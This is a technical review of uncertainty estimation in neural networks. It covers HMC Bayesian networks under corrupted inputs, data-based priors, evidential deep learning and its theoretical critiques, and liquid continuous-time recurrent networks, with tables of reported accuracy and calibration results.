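An earlier study by some of the same researchers tested a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The HMC average was more than 5 points more accurate than the ordinary network on clean images, but on heavily pixelated ones it was only 44% accurate, while the ordinary network was 69% accurate. In the new experiments, which used a smaller convolutional network, the HMC average also beat even the ensemble on clean images but did worse than a single ordinary network on every type of noise tested.

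The next table gives the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, including a mean-field variational version.

| Test images | Ordinary | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

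Pixels near the edge of the image, which are zero in every MNIST training image, explain much of this. The training data carry no information about the first-layer weights on these pixels, so their posterior equals the prior, and each HMC sample draws them at random from it. In the ordinary network, weight decay shrinks them to zero. When noise makes one of these pixels nonzero at test time, it has no effect on the ordinary network, but each sampled network multiplies it by a random weight.

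One such pixel has little effect, but a digit image has many. With the prior variance of 0.01 that the team used, 100 blank pixels with noise of variance 1 add a variance of 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1 to the input of every first-layer unit. A uniform change in brightness can be worse, because within each sampled network it shifts a unit's input by the same random amount for every image. If the shift is large enough, the predicted class depends on the sampled weights rather than the digit.

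The problem extends beyond blank pixels to any linear combination of inputs that is constant in training, such as the difference between two features that are always equal. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training digits vary least. This noise barely affected the ordinary network but reduced the HMC average's accuracy. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. In a convolutional network, the same argument applies to small patches of the image, because the first layer operates only on patches.

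Cruder approximations avoid part of the damage because they leave out some of the uncertainty about the weights. Mean-field layers miss the uncertainty about the difference between two equal features, so noise in that difference affects them less. But they keep the prior for the weight of a pixel that is always zero, so their accuracy under Gaussian noise lay between that of the other two. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles stay close to MAP estimates. Ensemble members keep different random weights for blank pixels only if they train without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks those weights towards zero, which protects accuracy but also removes a source of disagreement that could have helped detect unfamiliar input.

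### Accuracy and calibration under corruption

Besides accuracy, Izmailov and colleagues measured ECE and log-likelihood on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On average, HMC with a standard prior did better than the ordinary network on both. It did much worse than the ensemble under heavy corruption, and at the highest level of impulse noise and pixelation it also did worse than the ordinary network on both measures. For the larger residual network, HMC's average log-likelihood at the highest corruption level was slightly worse than the ordinary network's.

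The counter-evidence is therefore strongest against the idea that a better posterior makes predictions robust, and is mixed on confidence alone. Users could still object to a method that becomes unsure by distorting its own features, because the digits and photographs remain recognisable under many of these corruptions and the method discards information that a simpler network keeps.

The result can be defended on Bayesian grounds, because the training data do not show what light in a blank pixel would mean and the posterior reflects that uncertainty. But the posterior is only as sensible as the prior, which in these networks gave edge pixels the same chance of mattering as central ones. Most people who know what digits look like would expect edge pixels to matter less.

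### A prior that follows the data

The proposed remedy changes that assumption. The EmpCov prior, short for empirical covariance, gives the first-layer weights of each unit the distribution

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha S + \epsilon I)$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $\sigma^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $\alpha\sigma^2+\epsilon$. For a pixel that never changes it is just $\epsilon$, so every sample has a weight close to zero there. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

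With this prior, HMC became competitive with the ten-member ensemble in accuracy on shifted data, with the largest gains on noise and on images from other datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was also the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched the ensemble in ECE and log-likelihood. Several heavier-tailed priors that did not use the data still did badly under Gaussian noise, brightness changes and fog.

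EmpCov is only a partial remedy. HMC still did worse than an ordinary network on images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network for digits needed a second special prior. EmpCov also lowered one network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% when the training digits included pixels that revealed the label and the test digits did not. Those pixels varied widely in training, so the prior allowed them large weights.

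A small training set creates the same difficulty because it leaves many directions unexplored. With 50 training digits, HMC with a standard prior was 53.4% accurate and the ordinary network was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000 digits, both were about 90% accurate. These results run against the common argument that Bayesian methods help most when data are scarce.

### Realistic shifts in images and text

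*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared Bayesian methods on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice. The tasks include identifying animals at new camera sites, classifying land use in satellite images from later years, recognising treatments applied to cells in new laboratory batches and rating reviews by new customers. The team fine-tuned pretrained networks for every task except estimating wealth from satellite images. They used a signed version of ECE, which takes accuracy minus confidence without the absolute value, so it is negative when a model is overconfident.

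No single approximation won everywhere:

- **Variational layers** were better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout on animals and land use. On the cell images most variational methods were far less accurate than the alternatives.
- **Last-layer Laplace** had the best calibration of any single network on the animal photographs. On land use and cells it was overconfident, and less accurate than the other methods. Drawing more samples helped accuracy only slightly.
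- **Monte Carlo dropout** was better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning on customer reviews and more overconfident on a task of detecting toxic comments.

Variational layers were the most accurate method on both text tasks, but they were no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning. On the reviews they were significantly more overconfident, so choosing a method by accuracy alone would have made overconfidence worse there.

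For image classification, ensembling brought the larger improvement. Averages of several networks were more accurate and less overconfident than any single approximation, and making each member Bayesian helped only a little more. Ensembles barely helped on text, probably because every member started from the same pretrained weights and ended near the same solution. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so this finding may not extend to other language models.

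Seligmann and colleagues also measured how closely each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 matched those of an HMC average. On corrupted images, single networks with dropout or one of the newer variational methods came closer than a deep ensemble did. They reasonably treat this as a sign of a better posterior approximation. But given the results of Izmailov and colleagues, resembling HMC on noisy images is not a reason to prefer a method, at least with a standard prior. Other researchers have also questioned whether those HMC samples represent the posterior faithfully, because predictions from separate runs agreed poorly.

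### A 2026 test on noisy images

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) proposes a method that makes each unit switch at random between two activation functions and averages five runs. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the paper compares this method with five runs of Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.2, an ensemble of five networks and a last-layer Laplace approximation.

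| Noise level | Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.0% | 0.015 |
| 1 | Deep ensemble | 85.0% | 0.042 |
| 1 | Random activations | 84.0% | 0.040 |
| 1 | Last-layer Laplace | 28.3% | 0.213 |
| 3 | Monte Carlo dropout | 43.9% | 0.184 |
| 3 | Deep ensemble | 43.0% | 0.276 |
| 3 | Random activations | 43.1% | 0.202 |
| 3 | Last-layer Laplace | 12.4% | 0.222 |
| 5 | Monte Carlo dropout | 17.2% | 0.263 |
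| 5 | Deep ensemble | 15.9% | 0.266 |
| 5 | Random activations | 17.0% | 0.162 |
| 5 | Last-layer Laplace | 11.4% | 0.288 |

Dropout was the best calibrated method at the two lower noise levels, and at the middle one its ECE was about nine points below the ensemble's. Zamyatin and colleagues found the opposite on heavily corrupted images, where the ensemble had the lower ECE, so neither method is reliably better calibrated than the other. By the middle level every method had an ECE of at least 0.18, which is far too high to trust a fixed confidence threshold.

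The Laplace row is hard to believe. Accuracy fell from 93.8% on clean images to 28.3% under the mildest noise, where an ensemble of similar networks kept 85.0%. The approximation keeps the trained network's features and should leave most predicted classes unchanged, so the fall suggests a fault in the set-up. The paper doesn't explain it, which makes the row poor evidence against the method. The paper also reports three runs of the CIFAR-10 experiments in one place and one in another, so differences of a point or two between the remaining methods may be chance.

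## Evidential heads and what their evidence counts mean

Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and most Bayesian layers estimate uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same input. An evidential head replaces the output layer and needs only one pass through one network. Its outputs describe a probability distribution over possible predictions.

The idea resembles the forecast for the bent coin, which rose to 0.83 after nine heads and one tail. After 90 heads and 10 tails, it would be (90 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 0.89, with much less doubt about the coin's bias. The counts provide a prediction and show how much evidence supports it. An evidential head outputs numbers of the same form, but it computes them from the input instead of counting anything, so their meaning depends on how the head is trained.

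### Evidence for each class

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a function whose outputs cannot be negative, such as the ReLU. The network then gives each of the $K$ classes an amount of evidence $e_k$, from which

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

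The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each possible set of class probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ a density proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{\alpha_k-1}$. If every $\alpha_k$ is 1, all sets of class probabilities are equally likely. Larger values concentrate the distribution around its mean, which gives the predicted probabilities $p_k$. The uncertainty $u$ comes from subjective logic, a theory of reasoning from incomplete evidence. Each class receives a share $e_k/S$ of belief, and $u$ is the unassigned remainder, $K/S$.

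The table shows four cases with three classes.

| Evidence | $S$ | Uncertainty $K/S$ | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| (27, 0, 0) | 30 | 0.1 | 93%, 3%, 3% |
| (13.5, 13.5, 0) | 30 | 0.1 | 48%, 48%, 3% |
| (9, 9, 9) | 30 | 0.1 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Evidence of (27, 0, 0) and (13.5, 13.5, 0) gives the same uncertainty, although the first case has a clear winner and the second is a tie. $K/S$ depends only on the total evidence, so it measures a lack of evidence but not conflict between classes. A system that accepted every input with $K/S$ below 0.2 would act on the tie, so it also has to check the predicted probabilities. Conversely, no evidence and (9, 9, 9) give identical predictions and differ only in $K/S$, a difference that a softmax cannot express. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the usual interpretation, in which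 conflicting evidence is aleatoric uncertainty and missing evidence is epistemic. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) likewise treats the balance between classes and the certainty of the prediction as separate properties, which can occur in any combination.

### How training sets the evidence

For each training example, Sensoy and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-p_k)^2+\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right] + \lambda\,\text{KL}$$

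where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first term in the brackets is the squared error of the prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The last part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Dirichlet distribution with no evidence, calculated after setting the evidence for the true class to zero. It therefore penalises only evidence for wrong classes. Its weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, so that the network doesn't give up on difficult examples too early.

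With evidence of (27, 0, 0), the penalty is zero if the first class is correct and 4.1 if another class is. With (13.5, 13.5, 0), it is 2.9 whichever of the two leading classes is correct. Suppose an input is ambiguous by nature and belongs to either of two classes with equal probability. With the penalty at full weight, the average loss is lowest when each of those classes has evidence of only about 0.25, which gives an uncertainty of 0.86. The head can express a tie backed by plenty of evidence, but this loss discourages it, and the resulting output is much like one based on no evidence.

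Davies, Roig Vilamala and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, found signs of this in trained networks. They expected the penalty to remove evidence wherever classes overlap, lowering $S$ for classes the network often gets wrong. In some cases $S$ alone could distinguish the classes, and in text classification it did so about as accurately as the network's own predictions. The effect was weak or absent in two related methods that also train on out-of-distribution examples. A low $S$ may therefore mean that an input belongs to a difficult class, even if the training data contained many examples of that class.

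In the original tests, Sensoy and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, then trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested on the other five. On both sets of unfamiliar images, the evidential network's predictions were closer to an even split across the classes than those of dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks. On familiar images, its accuracy was 99.3% for digits and 83% for the five CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 99.4% and 76% for an ordinary network. When the researchers gradually rotated an image of a 1, the ordinary network confidently labelled it a 2 and then a 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

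To be fair to every method, the comparison used the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the measure of uncertainty. It therefore shows that the evidential network was less confident than the other methods on unfamiliar images, but it does not test whether $K/S$ distinguishes ignorance from conflict.

Later work often uses a different loss. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for two-class problems, describes a version that averages the log-likelihood loss over the Dirichlet distribution. Sensoy and colleagues had tried that version and found that it produced too much evidence and less stable results, so findings about one evidential head may not apply to another.

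### Four numbers for a forecast

For regression, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that the true value comes from a bell curve whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are both unknown. The head outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution over the two unknowns:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu\right)$$

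Here $\alpha$ is a single number and has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameters. The forecast is $\gamma$. In the usual interpretation, $\nu$ is the number of imaginary observations behind the estimate of the mean, and $2\alpha$ is the number behind the estimate of the variance. The two uncertainties are

$$\text{aleatoric} = E[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \operatorname{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

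With $\gamma=10$, $\nu=4$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=8$, the forecast is 10, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1. More imaginary observations of the mean (a larger $\nu$) would lower the epistemic variance but would not change the aleatoric variance.

Training needs a probability for the observed value $y$. Averaging the bell curve over all values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. It has $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom, which control how heavy the tails are, and a variance equal to the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances. The loss is

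$$-\log \text{St}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

The first part decreases as the fit improves. The second is a regulariser that penalises evidence in proportion to the error, so a large $\nu$ adds little to the penalty when the forecast is accurate and a lot when it is far off. Amini and colleagues could not use the penalty from classification, because the divergence from a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution with no evidence is undefined. They report that the network is overconfident without the regulariser and overestimates its uncertainty if $\lambda$ is too large.

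On nine standard regression datasets, the method had or tied for the best log-likelihood, and its errors were similar to those of an ensemble. A prediction took about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with more than 3 for dropout or an ensemble of five. The team also trained networks to estimate the distance of every pixel in more than 27,000 photographs of rooms. The evidential network's calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Its uncertainty rose on adversarial images and on outdoor driving scenes, which it had not seen in training.

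### One label per input

These results seem to support the claim that a single pass through a single network can estimate epistemic uncertainty. The claim depends on three assumptions: that a distribution over predictions is a sensible way to represent what a model doesn't know, that training on labels leads the network to the right distribution, and that the network outputs less evidence for unfamiliar inputs. Bayesian methods share the first assumption, but the other two are harder to defend.

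Networks can learn class probabilities from single labels because many similar inputs have different labels, and a proper scoring rule rewards matching the proportions. They have no comparable way to learn a distribution over those probabilities. How uncertain a network should be about them depends on how much data there was, and a single label shows only which class was correct.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a standard for judging an evidential head's epistemic uncertainty. The standard is how much predictions for one input would vary across many ordinary networks, each trained on a newly drawn training set of the same size. This spread is the uncertainty due to limited data. It leaves out other things a model may not know, and Jürgens and colleagues don't present it as the only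 correct definition, but an evidential head that represents epistemic uncertainty should come close to this spread.

They prove that without a regulariser, the usual losses give no reason to expect this. Some losses score only the distribution's average prediction, and many sets of Dirichlet parameters have the same average. For example, (2, 1, 1) and (20, 10, 10) both predict 50%, 25% and 25%, so they have the same loss for every label, but their uncertainties are 0.75 and 0.075. The labels cannot determine which is right, so the network may end up with either.

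Other losses, including Sensoy and colleagues', score each possible prediction and then average the scores. In their loss, multiplying all the Dirichlet parameters by the same number greater than 1 leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but shrinks the variance term, which has $S+1$ in its denominator, so without the regulariser the loss is lowest with infinite evidence. Jürgens and colleagues prove the same for any such loss that is convex in the predicted distribution, provided the network is flexible enough. The Dirichlet distribution then collapses to a single point, which represents complete certainty about the class probabilities even when the training set is small.

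With a regulariser, the solution is no longer arbitrary or infinitely certain, but $\lambda$ then sets the amount of uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues describe the regulariser as setting a total budget of uncertainty for the training inputs. They prove that for any source of data there is some $\lambda$ and some input for which the result differs from their standard. The theorem leaves open whether a well-chosen $\lambda$ could come close.

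Their simulation makes that look unlikely. As a single feature went from 0 to 0.5, the probability of one of two classes rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back again. They trained 100 ordinary networks on fresh samples to get a reference spread, then compared it with the output of evidential networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. The evidential intervals differed substantially from the reference at all six values of $\lambda$ tested between 0 and 0.5. In 40 runs on the same data without a regulariser, the evidence either varied widely between runs or was still growing after 15,000 epochs, depending on the loss, as the theorems predict. Adding a regulariser reduced both problems.

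### Different splits with the same fit

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, trace a similar ambiguity in the regression head to its t-distribution. The head outputs four numbers, but a t-distribution has only three parameters (location, width and degrees of freedom), so the labels cannot determine all four numbers. The table shows three outputs with the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha=3$ that define the same t-distribution.

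| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | $2\nu+\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

All three fit any set of labels equally well, yet the same total variance of 5 is mostly aleatoric in one and mostly epistemic in another. The regulariser distinguishes between them on the wrong basis. It multiplies the error by $2\nu+\alpha$, so the penalty is lowest for the smallest $\nu$, whatever the data look like. As $\nu$ approaches zero, the epistemic share of the variance given by the formulas approaches 100%.

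Meinert and colleagues repeated a toy experiment by Amini and colleagues with 50 networks, each trained on 1,000 points from a cubic curve with noise of standard deviation 3 everywhere. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, so the total uncertainty was about right. But the networks' aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7, less than a quarter of the true value, so the total was wrongly divided between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

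The epistemic estimate still rose outside the range of the training data. Meinert and colleagues explain this by following the networks through training. Large errors in the first few epochs reduce $\nu$ quickly, and it falls more slowly as the forecasts improve. Training stops long before $\nu$ reaches zero, so its final value mostly reflects how quickly the network learned to fit that part of the curve. Networks often learn slowly where data are scarce, which makes $\nu$ a useful signal, although it is not the variance that the formula is supposed to measure.

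When the test was repeated on photographs of rooms, the epistemic estimate was nearly the same as the width of the t-distribution, which normally reflects noise. An ordinary network that predicts a mean and a variance also gave higher variance to unfamiliar images. Longer training improved the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images but made calibration worse. Some of the evidential network's success at detecting unfamiliar images may therefore depend little on its evidence.

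### More data, same uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty about familiar inputs ought to shrink as the training set grows. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that for several common evidential classifiers it does not. They show that losses with quite different motivations all train the network towards the same fixed target. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, the Dirichlet parameters for an input $x$ are

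$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p(y=k\mid x)}{\lambda}$$

The formula does not include the number of training examples. Suppose an input belongs to the three classes with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0. With $\lambda=0.1$, the parameters are (9, 3, 1) and the uncertainty $K/S$ is 0.23. With $\lambda=0.01$, they are (81, 21, 1) and the uncertainty is 0.03. Choosing the smaller $\lambda$ therefore reduces the apparent epistemic uncertainty by a factor of about eight without any new data. Also, because the class probabilities sum to one, $S$ equals $K+1/\lambda$ for every familiar input, whether easy or ambiguous.

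Under Bayes' rule, the prior enters the posterior once and every example contributes to the likelihood, so the data gradually outweigh the prior. An evidential loss applies its regulariser again for each example, so regularisation grows in proportion to the sample size and the balance between the data and the regulariser stays the same.

The formula applies to belief matching, posterior networks and one form of prior networks, all of which output Dirichlet parameters. Shen and colleagues find that the squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues also has a fixed target, but it has no simple formula. They analyse a version that penalises all evidence, whereas the original exempts evidence for the true class. The conclusion about sample size should still hold for the original, because that loss is also a sum over examples, with a regulariser in each term. The proof does not cover the regression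 loss of Amini and colleagues.

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction on real data by training the same methods on samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with sample size, but average epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, stayed almost constant. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changed with $\lambda$ even though the data stayed the same.

### Evidence on unfamiliar inputs

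The losses described so far set the evidence only at training inputs. Some methods add out-of-distribution examples and train for zero evidence on them. Sensoy's and Amini's heads don't use such examples, and their losses don't require evidence to fall as an input moves away from the training data.

In an ordinary ReLU network, the evidence can even grow far from the data, because each output changes linearly there, as in the theorem on overconfidence. Suppose a two-class network gives evidence of $0.5x$ to one class and none to the other. At $x=2$ the uncertainty is 0.67, but at $x=100$ it is 0.04, and the predicted probability is 98%. In another direction, the outputs for both classes may decrease instead, in which case the evidence drops to zero and the uncertainty rises to 1.

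Posterior networks address this by calculating evidence from the estimated density of the training data in the network's features, multiplied by the number of training examples in each class, so evidence fades where training examples are rare. In tests by Shen and colleagues, however, neither this design nor training on out-of-distribution examples clearly improved detection of unfamiliar images. They attribute this partly to density estimates that work poorly even with a moderate number of features, and partly to sensitivity to network architecture.

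### When a ranking is enough

Even if most of this criticism is right, evidential heads can still be useful, because many applications only need the score to be higher for inputs that should be treated with more caution. If a system sends every input that scores above a threshold to a person, a score of 0.3 doesn't need a meaning of its own. Meinert and colleagues make this argument themselves. They recommend treating evidential regression as a heuristic and consider it valuable for systems that reject uncertain cases, because it is fast and needs no out-of-distribution training examples.

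Jürgens and colleagues also think evidential methods probably detect unfamiliar inputs well because detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. Shen and colleagues compare evidential methods to energy-based detectors, which train a classifier so that its combined output over all classes is large on familiar inputs and small on others. The sum $S$ has the same role in an evidential head. On CIFAR-10, detection improved each time they lowered $\lambda$, from 0.1 down to 0.0001. At the lowest value, the target uncertainty for every familiar image is about 0.001. This is absurd as a measure of uncertainty from limited data, but it makes an unfamiliar image with less evidence easier to spot.

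In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) predict whether people will click on a search result by multiplying the chance that they look at its position by the chance that they find it attractive. An evidential network predicts a distribution for the attractiveness of each result. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis show that their training objective is highest when every distribution collapses to a single point, and concede that it therefore cannot be expected to give the right spread. They use it anyway, citing Meinert and colleagues in defence, and report that the model captured uncertainty about data it had not seen.

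Another safe way to use the counts is with conformal prediction, which provides a coverage guarantee. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines evidential quantities into a score for this purpose. Misleading evidence may make the prediction sets larger than necessary, but the guarantee holds under the same conditions as for any other score.

The defence is reasonable for detection and for referring cases to people, as long as someone checks the ranking on inputs like those the system will receive. It doesn't justify adding the epistemic variance to a safety margin, or using $K/S$ to decide whether to collect more data. Even for ranking, methods that learn the spread from several networks are a competing alternative.

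### Learning the spread from several networks

Shen and colleagues locate the fault in the use of a single trained network. If nothing in the method varies with the training data, it has no way to find out how much the prediction depends on them. Their repair, Bootstrap Distillation, supplies that variation and then compresses it into one evidential head:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training data and train an ordinary classifier on each.
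2. Record the class probabilities that each classifier predicts for every training input.
3. Train one network whose Dirichlet distribution gives those recorded predictions a high density.

The evidence now has a target, which is the mean and spread of the classifiers' predictions. In a two-class problem, if the classifiers give one class an average probability of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and spread has an $S$ of 15. Four times as much data would typically halve the standard deviation, which raises $S$ to 63. Uncertainty on familiar inputs therefore shrinks as the training set grows, and Shen and colleagues confirmed this experimentally.

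The experiments compared Bootstrap Distillation with six standard evidential classifiers and two earlier distillation methods. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 were tested on detecting four kinds of unfamiliar or corrupted images and on identifying their own errors. Bootstrap Distillation and a method that distils an ordinary deep ensemble did better than the standard evidential classifiers, especially on CIFAR-100.

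This approach requires the extra training that evidential heads were meant to avoid. Someone has to train all the classifiers and then the final network, although only the final network has to run once the system is in use. The extra training may be worthwhile for a device that makes millions of fast predictions, but it may not be for a model that takes a lot of computation to train even once.

Distillation also can't add information that the classifiers lack. If they all make the same mistake on noisy inputs, as ensemble members do in the two-class example, the distilled head learns both their agreement and their overconfidence.

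## Liquid and other continuous-time recurrent networks

Most of the networks discussed so far make a prediction from one complete input. A network that steers a drone or monitors a patient receives a stream of readings and has to carry information from each one to the next. Recurrent networks do this with a hidden state, a list of numbers that changes with every reading. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), for years the dominant recurrent design, updates its state in discrete steps, regardless of the time between readings. A continuous-time network uses a differential equation to describe how its state changes over time, so it can handle readings that arrive at irregular intervals.

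Liquid networks are continuous-time recurrent networks whose units respond faster or slower depending on the input. Researchers often recommend them for noisy data. Some of their robustness comes from units that respond slowly and saturate, but saturation also allows noise to produce confident predictions.

### The liquid equation

In *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) loosely modelled each unit on the nerve cells of small animals. A unit's state $x$ follows

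$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+f\right)x + fA$$

Here $\tau$ is the unit's base time constant, $A$ is a learned constant, and $f$ is the output of a small neural network that receives the current input and the states of the units. The right side equals $-x/\tau + f(A-x)$. The first term decays the state towards zero, and the second pulls it towards $A$ with strength $f$, so $f$ acts as a gate.

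While $f$ is constant, the state moves exponentially towards a fixed value. That value and the time constant of the approach are

$$x_\infty = \frac{fA}{1/\tau+f}, \qquad \tau_{\text{sys}} = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau f}$$

The time constant is the time the state needs to cover 63% of the distance to its steady value. With $\tau=10$, the time constant is 9.1 when $f=0.01$ and 0.91 when $f=1$, so a strong input makes the unit respond ten times as fast. The output is a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the states plus a constant. In a classifier, this output is a logit.

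The gate depends on the changing state, so the equation has no simple exact solution. Hasani and colleagues compute it in small steps of length $\Delta$:

$$x(t+\Delta) = \frac{x(t)+\Delta f A}{1+\Delta\,(1/\tau+f)}$$

The network is slow because it takes several steps per reading. *MTLiquid* (2026), a study of liquid networks for health monitoring, names this slowness as the main limitation of this design.

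A later closed-form version removes the steps. Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, give its usual form as

$$x(t) = \sigma(-ft)\,g + \bigl[1-\sigma(-ft)\bigr]\,h$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $t$ is the elapsed time, and $f$, $g$ and $h$ are small networks that receive the input and the state. The new state is a blend of $g$ and $h$, and with a positive $f$ it moves towards $h$ as time passes. If $g=0.2$, $h=0.8$ and $f=1$, the state is 0.5 at time zero and 0.77 after three time units. According to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* by Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), this version matches the accuracy of the original at a much lower computational cost.

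The survey also points out that an LSTM has something like an adjustable time constant, because its forget gate sets how much of the old state is kept at each step. A gate of 0.9 gives a time constant of about 9.5 steps, and a gate close to 1 preserves the state almost indefinitely. An LSTM can therefore also average over many readings, although it has no built-in measure of the time between them.

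### How slow units average out brief noise

Suppose a unit with a fixed time constant $\tau$ receives a noisy reading at regular intervals of $\Delta$ and moves towards each one until the next arrives. It covers a fraction $k = 1-e^{-\Delta/\tau}$ of the distance each time. If the noise is independent between readings and has variance $v$, the noise in the state eventually has variance

$$\frac{k}{2-k}\,v$$

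With $\tau=1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, $k$ is 0.095 and the variance is 5% of $v$. A slower unit removes more noise but takes longer to respond to a real change. A constant error, such as one from a sensor that always reads too high, passes through in full.

A liquid unit also limits the effect of a single spike. Jiang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Liquid Gated Attention*, solve a simplified equation for one unit without feedback. Over an interval $\delta$, the share of the old state that survives is

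$$G = \exp\left(-\frac{\delta}{\tau}-\int f\,dt\right)$$

and the rest of the new state comes from $A$. (The simplification makes the state drift towards $A$ even without input, whereas the original unit returns to zero.) If the gate cannot exceed 1, a spike that lasts 0.05 time units adds at most 0.05 to the integral, however tall it is. It can therefore move the state by at most about 5% of its distance from $A$.

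Longer disturbances are harder to remove. Strong noise that opens the gate also shortens the unit's time constant, so the unit averages over a shorter period just when a longer one would help.

Even when averaging works, it does not measure uncertainty. The state of the fixed-speed unit above contains the average of the readings but not their spread, so a long run of steady readings of 1 and a long run alternating between 0 and 2 leave the unit within 0.05 of the same state. The readout then gives nearly the same probability for both, although the second run may come from a faulty sensor. Other units could learn to track the spread if the noise level varied during training.

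### Robust behaviour in the air and with missing data

The best-known example of robust behaviour comes from *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023), in which liquid networks flew a drone using camera images. *A Novel Uncertainty-Aware Liquid Neural Network for Noise-Resilient Time Series Forecasting* (Akpinar, Atila and colleagues, 2025) summarises the tests, which included flying to a target, tracking a moving one and coping with difficult conditions. The liquid networks consistently outperformed conventional models when the surroundings changed.

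The flight results are evidence that the steering commands remained good in unfamiliar surroundings, but they do not measure confidence, because a steering command comes without a probability. A network could complete more flights than other networks and still give no warning before the flights that fail.

Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026) compared the closed-form version with an LSTM in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*. They trained both on complete data, then removed random parts of the test sequences. The two tasks, each with ten classes, were recognising handwritten digits recorded by a camera that registers changes in brightness and recognising sketches from their pen strokes. The table gives accuracy.

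| Share removed | Digits, LSTM | Digits, liquid | Sketches, LSTM | Sketches, liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 91.8% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 58.3% | 71.7% | 40.9% | 41.5% |
| 70% | 36.5% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 22.5% |

The liquid network was much more accurate on digits with 30% or 50% of the data missing, but the LSTM was more accurate on sketches with 30% missing. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Thu and colleagues did not measure calibration, so the results do not show whether either network's confidence fell with its accuracy.

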